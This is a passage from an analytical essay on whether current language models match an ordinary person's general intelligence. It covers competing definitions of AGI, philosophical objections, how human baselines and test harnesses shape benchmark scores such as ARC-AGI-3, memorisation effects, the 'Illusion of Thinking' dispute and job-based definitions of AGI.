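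A more fundamental question is what the breadth should range over. In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is any situation in which the agent acts and receives observations and rewards, such as a board game or a kitchen. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum taken over every computable environment μ.

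V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments carry more weight than complicated ones. Excelling at one game raises only one term of the sum, so an agent can score higher by doing moderately well in very many environments. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out the total exactly, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning the definition into a usable test would be difficult in practice.

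The formula contains no human and no passing mark, so it cannot be used to decide whether the care assistant sets the bar. Its use of "breadth" is also ambiguous. Chen and his co-authors count domains such as mathematics and language, but a model may answer questions about law, chemistry and poetry while working in only one kind of environment, where a person types a question and waits. In one shift the care assistant deals with a kitchen, a medication chart and a family quarrel. Models that operate software have narrowed this gap, and a typed question can describe almost any environment, but describing a good response to a quarrel is easier than managing the quarrel itself.

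Several philosophers also thought that intelligence must include choosing what to do. One commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argued that nobody specifies the task in an open-ended situation, so a generally intelligent system must work out what is worth doing. The care assistant does this when she notices the tea that a resident has left. Chen and colleagues reply by imagining an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers, but only when asked. They think we would call it intelligent, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than for intelligence. But an oracle could explain what the untouched tea might mean only after somebody else had noticed the cup, so the person asking would do part of the work. Another commenter suspected that companies deliberately keep their products from forming goals because unpredictable ones would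 be dangerous. If so, the lack of goals is not a permanent limit of the technology.

The two sides disagree most directly about learning. Children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. Goldfeder and his co-authors argue for measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks. The chess example supports both views. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both took up an unfamiliar game, the faster learner would probably soon be ahead. If general intelligence includes the ability to handle unfamiliar situations, we can learn something about it from how long each master studied that we can't learn from how well they play now.

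### Whether the models match an ordinary person

The argument's phrase "at least as much" makes sense only if a machine and a person can be ranked. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt this in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They also think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they deny that anyone can combine those goals and environments into a single scale without making arbitrary choices. They see no principled reason to treat the human pattern of abilities as the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling.

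Without such a scale, a machine clearly has at least as much ability as the care assistant only if it equals or beats her in everything that counts. Current models don't have to be perfect to meet this condition, but one serious weakness is enough to fail it. By this standard, the claim by Chen and his co-authors is true for mathematics and general knowledge, but open to dispute for remembering a household's habits over a year. They could fairly reply that we forgive the care assistant's own serious weaknesses, such as algebra, but their claim would then be about a reasonable balance of strengths, which is looser than matching her. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would partly accept this looser claim. They think a foolish error doesn't by itself show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent score on one type of task doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

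Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a long version of their reply in Nature, also dispute the facts. They write that models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set their tasks and correct the results. They also played down the proofs that models had produced by February 2026, which concerned problems from a list by Paul Erdős. Some of those problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. That isn't true of the Riemann hypothesis, so this part of the reply is now less convincing. The dependence on people is harder to dismiss, since even Alpöge says he steered Claude towards the right approach.

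A commenter on Leiter Reports also objects that the comparison ignores resources, and that a human with a model's memory, data and energy supply might do at least as well. The commenter compares the models to a projectile from a huge cannon, which covers the distance without flying as a bird does. Resources certainly matter for judging efficiency, but they matter less for judging ability, since an airliner can fly even though it burns far more fuel than a goose.

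### What a machine's behaviour proves

Even if a model did everything the care assistant can do at a keyboard, that would not prove that intelligence explains its performance. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin gives an old counterexample, a machine that only looks up replies in a gigantic table listing every possible typed input with a suitable reply. The machine could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent, though the people who compiled the table would be.

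A table that stores a reply to every possible message could never exist. An alphabet of 30 characters allows about 10¹⁴⁸ messages of 100 characters, while estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. Maudlin knows this but considers it irrelevant, because his point is that correct output and intelligence are different concepts. His argument succeeds against a definition of intelligence as correct output. It has less force against an inference to the best explanation, which only has to compare explanations that could be true. A system small enough to build cannot store every reply, so it must use patterns that connect one question with another, and this is at least part of what we mean by understanding a subject. Maudlin adds that language models now prove that an unintelligent system need not be larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models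 are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Maudlin's other argument doesn't depend on the table. When we judge that a person is intelligent, we already know that she has a human brain and isn't reading the answers off a phone, and this knowledge rightly affects what her behaviour proves. Maudlin compares this to a shopper who can usually recognise real fruit at a glance. If the shopper learned that many people had been making objects that look like fruit, he would be right to stop relying on a glance.

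Probability theory supports him. Let G be the claim that someone or something is generally intelligent, and B the behaviour we observe. Then

P(G | B) / P(not G | B) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(B | G) / P(B | not G)].

The last factor compares how likely the behaviour is with general intelligence and without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a candidate with general intelligence has a 90% chance of passing an examination, and that we start with even odds that the candidate has it. If an unassisted person without general intelligence would pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises the probability of general intelligence to about 99%. If a machine without it would pass 45% of the time, because its training text contained many similar questions, the same pass raises the probability to only 67%. One can therefore require stronger evidence from a machine than from a person without being prejudiced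 against machines.

Given this calculation, Chen and his co-authors could respond with behaviour that would be unlikely without general intelligence. Solving problems that nobody had solved before is better evidence than passing examinations, because there is no answer to copy. If the machine's 45% fell to 5% on such problems, success would raise the probability of G to about 95%. But the problems would have to come from many fields, because a machine with an immense talent for mathematics alone could prove the Riemann hypothesis, just as Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess without general intelligence.

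Alfredo Vannacci's letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026), goes further than Maudlin. He writes that we have no alternative explanation for human cognitive behaviour, but we do have one for the models, because we know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. In his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain. By that standard, a complete account of the brain in terms of cells and chemistry would rule out human intelligence too. But describing the mechanism behind an ability doesn't show that the ability isn't real. The models' mechanism is also less well known than Vannacci suggests. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, admits that researchers don't know why their efforts to build such capable systems worked.

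Quattrociocchi and colleagues also stress that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the pigeons went on to sort photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason abstractly. Chen and his co-authors can easily answer this example because they require breadth, and the pigeons' skill was narrow.

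In one study, people and language models judged the reliability of news outlets under the same conditions, and their final classifications often agreed. When the evidence was thin or contradictory, however, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues rightly take this as proof that matching outputs can hide different processes. But the researchers found the difference by examining more behaviour, since they looked at the judges' confidence as well as their decisions. The study therefore doesn't rule out behaviour as evidence, but it shows that final answers alone are too small a sample of it. It also gives a specific reason to doubt that the models of the time had the ability Marcus asked for, to know when they don't know.

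The original argument is ambiguous about whether broad and deep performance is general intelligence or only evidence of it. If it is general intelligence, the conclusion follows logically and how a machine works is irrelevant. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, attributes this kind of position to Chen and his co-authors and traces it to functionalism, the theory that a mental state consists in what it does. If performance is only evidence, then Maudlin is right that other evidence counts too. The informal definition they start from suggests the first reading, but they also talk of inferring intelligence from behaviour, which suggests the second. The argument is easier to defend on the second reading, but then the evidence as a whole has to support it.

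### What people have used "AGI" to mean

Someone could accept every step so far and still refuse to call today's models AGI, arguing that the term has long meant something more impressive than an ordinary person. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the Nature article, makes this objection. It says people adopted "AGI" for something beyond ordinary AI after marketing had attached the name "AI" to all sorts of machine learning, and that they often use it interchangeably with "superintelligence". The term brings to mind the androids of science fiction. Others object that warnings about AGI have for years described a machine that could transform or destroy human society, which a machine that matches the average person at desk work could not do.

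Marcus has some evidence of how people used the term "AGI" before ChatGPT. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, with five criteria. Ordinary untrained people could meet only three of them, and he recalls that the field generally found the list reasonable. He also proposed a definition that required flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". By Marcus's account, Legg lowered the standard in 2023, whereas Legg thought the sceptics were raising it so high that most humans would fail.

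The history doesn't clearly favour either man. Legg helped coin the term, so his use of it is unlikely to be a newcomer's mistake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that Ben Goertzel, who also helped popularise it, held that AGI is not tied to particular human characteristics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom kept a separate word, superintelligence, for intellects that greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains, which would have been unnecessary if AGI already meant that. Marcus later co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which sets the bar at the abilities of a well-educated adult, above those of the care assistant but far below those of the best experts.

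How people use the term "AGI" can show that a headline will mislead them. Someone who has read for years that AGI will cure diseases or end civilisation will misunderstand an announcement that it has arrived if the announcement means only that a model matches an ordinary adult on most mental tasks. But we can't learn what the model can do from how people use the term, and a writer can avoid most of the confusion by stating the standard.

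### Which disagreements would change a prediction

If everyone stopped using the words "general" and "intelligence" and said only what they expected people and machines to do, the dispute over whether humans are general would mostly disappear. LeCun and Hassabis both expect Carlsen to lose to a good chess program, and both know that people can learn plumbing, medicine or chess. The dispute over who changed the standard for general intelligence would also disappear. So would the disagreement about a machine that always behaved exactly like an intelligent person, since Maudlin might still deny that it was intelligent but would not expect it to behave any differently.

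Researchers would still disagree about how well models handle unfamiliar problems. If a model's success depends on how closely new problems resemble its training material, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues suspect, its performance should drop markedly when a task changes in ways that would hardly trouble a person. If its competence is flexible, as Chen and colleagues argue, its performance should drop no more than an ordinary person's. One could test this by giving a new clerk and a model the same week of instruction in an office's unfamiliar filing system, then changing some of the rules. The trial would also show whether the model learns as quickly as the clerk, reports uncertainty, and detects a missing document that nobody asked about.

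Goldfeder and his co-authors also predict that specialised systems will outperform general ones. They expect that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a dedicated protein-folding system at folding proteins. This would matter a great deal to anyone deciding what to build, and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which they cite, is a strong example. But they allow an exception for general systems that develop specialised parts internally, and they think the best current models already work partly this way. With that exception, a general model that beat the specialised systems would not count against the prediction, so it needs a stricter form before it can be tested.

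## What a matching test score shows

Suppose the model and the new clerk both scored 80% on the office's filing trial. The manager still couldn't conclude much. The clerk might be unusually good or bad at filing, or might have worked from memory while the model had the rules in front of it. The two might also have reached 80% in different ways, in which case they might perform differently on work unlike the trial. Published claims that a model has matched the average person often leave the same doubts open.

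### Who took the test

Most benchmarks for language models have no human baseline, so there is no human score for a model to match. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of whether such benchmarks measure what their creators claim, found a baseline in 146 papers and none in 305, or about two-thirds.

Where a human baseline exists, it may come from very few people. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers long used to test image recognition. Its human score came from a single graduate student, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). A program that beat this score had beaten one person, who may have been much better or worse than most at tasks such as telling dog breeds apart.

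*BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for judging benchmarks, calls for benchmark makers to report a human score, explain how they obtained it, and say whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, also calls for details of how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. These details can decide whether a model is reported as better or worse than people. A model that scores 60% on a biology test would beat members of the public who average 30% but lose to biologists who average 75%.

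### What "100%" means on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI puzzles have an unusually careful human baseline, but it is easy to misread. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, tested the ARC-AGI-2 tasks on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two people solved. It therefore describes the tasks as 100% solvable by humans, but the average individual scored only about 60%. A model that scored 75% would be well ahead of the average test-taker but 25 points below the 100% figure for humans as a group.

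ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. Designers reworked the games that failed. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by construction. It means that at least two of each game's ten testers solved it, and doesn't show that any one person could solve every game.

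A short calculation shows how difficult a game could be and still pass. If a share s of the public can complete the game, the probability that at least two of ten testers do so is

1 − (1 − s)¹⁰ − 10s(1 − s)⁹.

A game that only one person in five can complete has a 62% chance of meeting the rule for choosing games, and a game that only one in ten can complete still has a 26% chance. Many of the games were easier than this, since six or more people solved them, but the rule doesn't guarantee that an ordinary person could finish most of them.

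The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on a second human figure, which measures efficiency. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, and takes the upper median as the baseline h. If four people finished, for example, the baseline is the third-best of them. A machine that takes a actions gets

S = (h/a)²

for the level, up to a cap of 1.15, and zero if it doesn't finish. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more.

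People who fail a level have no effect on its baseline. If four of the ten testers finish, the third-best finisher ranks third out of all ten, so a machine that matches the baseline has done better than the typical tester. The testers were also not a random sample of adults. They came to a testing centre in San Francisco on a weekday and were paid at least $115, plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation left out sessions in which people made little effort. These methods are reasonable for checking whether a game is fair, but the resulting baseline reflects motivated, successful players.

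"Human-level" may mean something different in another set of games. *VISTA* (2026), which describes software for playing such games, uses the foundation's baseline for ARC-AGI-3. It also reports scores on a collection called AI GameStore, where 100 is the published median human score. The two sets of scores therefore compare the machine with different groups of people.

### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

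When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.50%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's new model in two different set-ups. The set-ups differed in their harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes back its moves, and controls what information it can keep from one move to the next.

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. This is a little like solving a maze with severe amnesia and a notebook, where success also depends on deciding well what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record of a long game so the model can keep using it.

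The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Two settings lower, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Memory affected its score on this test more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above the best result in the Standard harness.

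Before Astra came out, OpenAI had noticed the effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had published the same comparison without mentioning the harness, notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement in one generation.

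ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models, because every company's model then works under the same conditions. It may not be the best way to compare a model with people. The human testers could remember the previous move without writing it down, so the adapter gives Astra something every tester had, but the testers had no scratch pad. Neither harness puts the model in quite the same position as a person, and perhaps no harness could.

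Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, with its built-in tools, because people use the whole system and companies often don't disclose how the parts work. They admit that intelligence then appears to depend on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Memory between moves seems more like being allowed to stay in the room after each move than like having a calculator, so I would count the adapter's result as Astra's own.

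Other harnesses give more help than that. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own programs, and for a maze game with guards it built separate tools for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the testers had no such tools. A harness can also contain its designers' ideas about particular games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a harness from Duke University raised an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0.0% on another. The Provider Adapter is less likely to contain such ideas, because its features are for managing long conversations of any kind and it succeeded on nearly all the games in a set that isn't public.

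With the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it was better at these games than the median successful player. ARC Prize calls this a milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

### Wason's four cards

Conditions also affect people's scores. The standard demonstration is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, K, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The task is to work out which cards you must turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

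The right answer is D and 7. The D needs turning because any number but 3 on its back would break the rule. Most people overlook the 7, which would break the rule if it had a D on its back. The K doesn't need turning, because the rule concerns only cards with a D. Many people want to turn the 3, but nothing on its back could break the rule.

*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined the results of 228 experiments that used three kinds of rule. Abstract rules were like the one about D and 3. Everyday rules were about things such as destinations and means of transport. The third kind was about what people may or must do, such as a rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19.

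| Cards chosen | Abstract rule | Everyday rule | Rule about what is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

The labels in the first column stand for the matching cards in the other versions. Under the beer rule, the correct choices are the person drinking beer and the person who is under age.

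The 19% probably overstates how often people choose correctly, because the percentages cover only those who made one of the four choices listed. In one large experiment that Ragni and colleagues describe, about 6% of the 351 participants made the correct choice. Counting only participants who made one of those four choices would raise that to about 9%. Four cards allow 16 combinations, so choosing at random would also be correct about 6% of the time.

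Familiar content can explain only part of the rise from 19% to 64%, because everyday rules brought the figure to just 29%. The beer version also changes the task from checking whether a rule is true to looking for people who may be breaking it. An under-age drinker doesn't make the law false, so the two versions are different problems even though the correct cards correspond. *A cheater-detection module?* criticises evolutionary psychologists for taking the better results as evidence of a special mental mechanism for detecting cheats. A simpler possibility is that looking for rule-breakers directs attention to the cards that matter.

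A model that solved half the problems of each kind would score far above people on the abstract version and below them on the beer version. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports similar effects in models of that time. Its tests included realistic rules, arbitrary rules, and shuffled rules, such as one that doctors must have a parachute.

The time allowed for thinking matters too. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) limited models without special training in reasoning to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) when they had to answer directly, and to 6,000 when they were told to reason step by step. The difference is like that between making a person answer immediately and giving her several sheets of paper to work on. Researchers comparing models with people should report which of these conditions the people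 had.

### What ordinary adults score

Wason's participants were often students, so their results are weak evidence about adults in general. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills is better evidence because it tests large samples of people aged 16 to 65. In the latest round, held in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023, about a quarter of adults in the average OECD country were at Level 1 or below in numeracy. People at Level 1 can do simple sums with whole numbers or money but may struggle when a problem needs several steps. About 14% reached the top two levels, 4 and 5.

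The survey also tested adaptive problem solving, the ability to reach a goal when the method isn't obvious and the situation may change. About 29% of adults were at Level 1 or below, and only about 5% reached Level 4, the highest level.

These figures make it unsurprising that a model can beat the average adult on written mathematics, but they also make it less clear what that result means. A care assistant who scores at Level 1 may still work out every week how many tablets to order, because she knows the residents, has the packets in front of her and can count again. The survey measures how she handles an unfamiliar written problem, so her score doesn't show the limit of what she can do with numbers.

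### Whether mistakes show a lack of ability

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended a strong version of this view, arguing that experiments like Wason's could never show that ordinary people lack the ability to reason. He thought our standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered intuitions, so ordinary people cannot be incompetent by those standards. On his account, when an experimenter marks someone's answer wrong, either something such as a lapse of attention has interfered with the person's performance or the experimenter has used the wrong standard.

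Wason's task offers some support for the wrong-standard explanation. *Optimal data selection* argues that people use a Bayesian method, adjusting their degrees of belief as evidence comes in, and that the most common card choices are rational by this standard. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a new tablet always causes a rash. Of 1,000 residents in several care homes, 20 take the tablet, and 2% of residents have a rash for other reasons.

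- If the tablet always causes a rash, about 40 residents have one, and about half of them take the tablet.
- If the tablet has no effect, about 20 residents have a rash, and only about 2% of them take it.

Asking a resident with a rash what she takes is therefore very informative, because the answer "the new tablet" is about 25 times as likely if the rule is true as it is if the tablet has no effect. This corresponds to turning the 3, the logically incorrect choice. Asking a resident without a rash corresponds to turning the 7. Her answer could refute the rule outright, but even if the tablet has no effect, 98 times out of 100 she won't be taking it, and the doctor will learn almost nothing.

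This is a sensible way to investigate the world, because causes and effects are often rare. But Wason asked about four particular cards, and testing the rule on those cards requires turning over the 7 but not the 3. The Bayesian account explains why the mistake is natural, and it may show that people are good at solving a different and more useful problem, but it doesn't show that they solved the one Wason gave them.

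The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether reasoning errors are just random slips. They found that people who did better on tests of general mental ability gave the textbook answer more often on many reasoning problems, including abstract versions of Wason's. If errors came only from random lapses of attention, a person's error on one problem would be little help in predicting how they did on the next, so some of the errors reflect lasting differences between people. These differences need not be in how well people understand logic, since a person with less working memory might understand the rule and still lose track of one of the four cards.

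Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, reports that in a repeated version of the task, people who learned the results of their choices switched from looking for examples of the rule to looking for counterexamples. They evidently could see the point of a counterexample, even if they hadn't thought to look for one at first. Cohen's conclusion seems too strong, because it allows no result to count against competence. But someone who corrects an error after a hint plainly has more competence than someone who keeps making it.

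In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines. A machine may fail because of how it receives a problem or has to respond, just as a person may fail because they are tired or saw an image too briefly. He recommended placing people and machines under comparable limits before drawing conclusions about what either can do. Astra's two scores are an example, since a memory limit could have been mistaken for an inability to solve the games.

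The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* notes that competence often involves robustness as well as accuracy, so a system that answers correctly only when the question has a particular wording may perform well without being competent. A failure may also hide an ability, but we shouldn't assume that every failure does. When a model succeeds only with help, a useful test is whether the help removes an obstacle or supplies part of the solution. Letting a model keep its memory removes an obstacle, whereas a harness that includes a strategy for one particular game supplies part of the solution.

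### Whether the same score reflects the same ability

Even with the right people and fair conditions, a test can measure different things in a person and a machine. Psychologists call a test valid if it measures the ability it is meant to. They establish this by studying people, for instance by showing that those who do well on a reasoning test also do well at work that needs reasoning. That evidence doesn't automatically apply to a language model.

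The simplest way for it to fail is memorisation. Suppose a model has seen a share c of the questions before and answers those correctly from memory. On the rest it has a probability p of being right. Its expected score is

s = c + (1 − c)p, so p = (s − c)/(1 − c).

If the model scores 90%, it gets 80% of the new questions right if it has memorised half the test, but only 50% of them right if it has memorised 80% of the test. Someone who doesn't know what share of the questions it has memorised can't tell from the score which is the case.

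This is why Burnell and colleagues want tests that their makers keep private, independent checks on both the tasks and the results, and several formats for each ability. They also want repeated trials, because a model can answer the same question very differently on different occasions. A person who can prove a theorem one day can usually prove it the next, so a single test is better evidence of a person's ability than of a model's.

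Memorisation can also show up in test scores. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the competition for American school students. People did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was easier, but models did worse. One possible reason is that some of the 2024 questions were in the models' training data, though people and models might also find different things hard.

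Keeping the questions private doesn't completely solve the problem. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The private puzzles would then be new to the model but of a familiar kind. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning record in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colours, although nobody had mentioned ARC or the colours to it.

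People also practise for tests, and we don't usually call it cheating when a student works through old papers. The difference is that we can use the student's score to predict other abilities, because people's abilities tend to go together. Suppose two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, and a woman scores two standard deviations above average on one of them. Our best guess is that she is one standard deviation above average on the other, and if the scores follow bell curves, the chance that she is below average on it is only about one in eight. Employers who give applicants a reasoning test rely on this kind of prediction.

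The 0.5 comes from a population of people with similar brains, childhoods and schools, so it isn't evidence about a machine with a different history. A company can train a model on a vast number of mathematical problems without making it better at noticing an untouched cup of tea. Researchers could study how abilities go together across many models, but these might all have learned from similar text, and the next model might be trained differently. A machine's score is good evidence about tasks like those in the test, but the less a task resembles them, the more one needs to check it directly.

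A poor test can also underestimate a model. With the Duke harness, the same model went from zero to 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game while receiving the same kind of input. This counts against some people's suspicion that models failed because they couldn't make sense of how the games presented each picture. In hindsight, some of the models' apparent inability to explore an unfamiliar game was difficulty keeping track, though before Astra it would have been reasonable to conclude from the official scores that they could barely explore one.

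### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Most of these problems appeared together in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. They used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row must change places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

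The researchers compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same models that didn't write out their thinking. The models tested included versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On easy puzzles, the standard models did as well or better and used less text. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On puzzles beyond a certain size, both kinds failed completely. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi deteriorated at about eight disks, after which models broke the rules, repeated positions or produced invalid sequences.

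Two other results seemed even more damaging. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their limit. Showing them an explicit method for solving the puzzle also did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to plan.

People fail at long puzzles too. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without an error, but that wouldn't mean they can't reason. The study had no human baseline for the puzzles, so it doesn't show whether the models failed sooner than ordinary adults would. Marcus argues that we expect a calculator to be right every time. That is a fair point for someone choosing a tool, but it doesn't show that the models were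 worse at reasoning than people.

A sudden collapse can also come from small, steady errors. Suppose a solver understands the method perfectly but slips on 1% of its moves and never corrects itself. Its chance of finishing is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 1 in 29,000 |

The solver's understanding is the same in every row. Giving it an explicit method wouldn't help, because it already has one. The calculation shows that accuracy can collapse without a collapse in reasoning, but it doesn't show that this is what happened or explain the drop in effort. A person would probably keep the error rate down by using real disks or by stopping to check.

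*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes a similar criticism. It objects to measuring a puzzle's difficulty by the number of moves, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a trivial rule, while a much shorter puzzle may require searching among alternatives. In a preliminary test, several models wrote, with very high accuracy, a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The full solution has 32,767 moves. Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens allowed fewer than two tokens per move, so no model could have written out the whole list.

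The program is good evidence that the models had the method, but weaker evidence that they could derive it by reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have learned the program from its training text. The limit on length also doesn't explain the failures at eight or ten disks, where the list of moves would have fitted easily. The steady-error explanation is more promising for those failures, and researchers could test it by letting models check their position after each move and seeing whether they recover.

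River Crossing had a more basic fault in that some of its puzzles were impossible to solve. Apple allowed three in the boat for the larger puzzles, and with that limit there is no solution for six or more pairs. Critics soon pointed out that the study had included these puzzles and counted the models' failure to solve them as errors. A score of zero on them is not evidence about the models' ability.

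The models in Apple's study are more than a year out of date. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that the best current models can plan in unfamiliar puzzles, since those games require a player to discover the rules as well as follow them. But it doesn't show how many disks Astra could move without a mistake if it had to write out every step and couldn't check its position.

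## Paid work as the measure of AI

Some researchers would rather judge machines by work that people are paid to do than by puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in 2005. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as writing that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid".

### What the definitions count

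Nilsson's standard requires a machine to do each task well enough for somebody to pay for it, so the machine doesn't have to be better than the people who do the task now. But the machine has to do a very wide range of tasks, since people get paid for everything from auditing banks to helping a man out of a bath. Some of this work requires a body, so a machine without one would fail, however well it reasoned.

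OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system can fall short of people at some of this work and still qualify, but it must outperform them at the rest, not just match them, and do so with little supervision. The charter's definition doesn't specify which people, or how to measure "most". In a town with twenty care assistants who each earn $30,000 a year and ten accountants who each earn $80,000, a machine that outperformed only the accountants would qualify if "most" were measured by wages (57%), but not if it were measured by jobs (a third). If competition from the machine then cut the accountants' pay to $20,000, accounting would make up only a quarter of the wages, and the machine would no longer qualify by either measure.

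Surveys of AI researchers have counted professions or tasks instead. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A typical human can't fill a tooth, so "typical" presumably means typical of the people in each profession, though the wording doesn't make this clear.

A 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues set a higher standard, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Aguilera Briones reports that the median forecast for this was 2047. The median forecast for the full automation of labour, when machines meet the same standard in every occupation, was 2116. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, although Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence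 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should soon be able to do every occupation, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. Either the wording swayed the respondents or they think a job involves much more than its tasks.

| Definition | What it counts | Comparison | Does cost matter? | Does adoption matter? |
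|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Paid tasks | Whoever does them for pay | Not mentioned | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified | Only through the value of the work | No |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | Most professions | A typical human | Not mentioned | No |
| Grace and colleagues, first question | Every task | Human workers | Yes | No |
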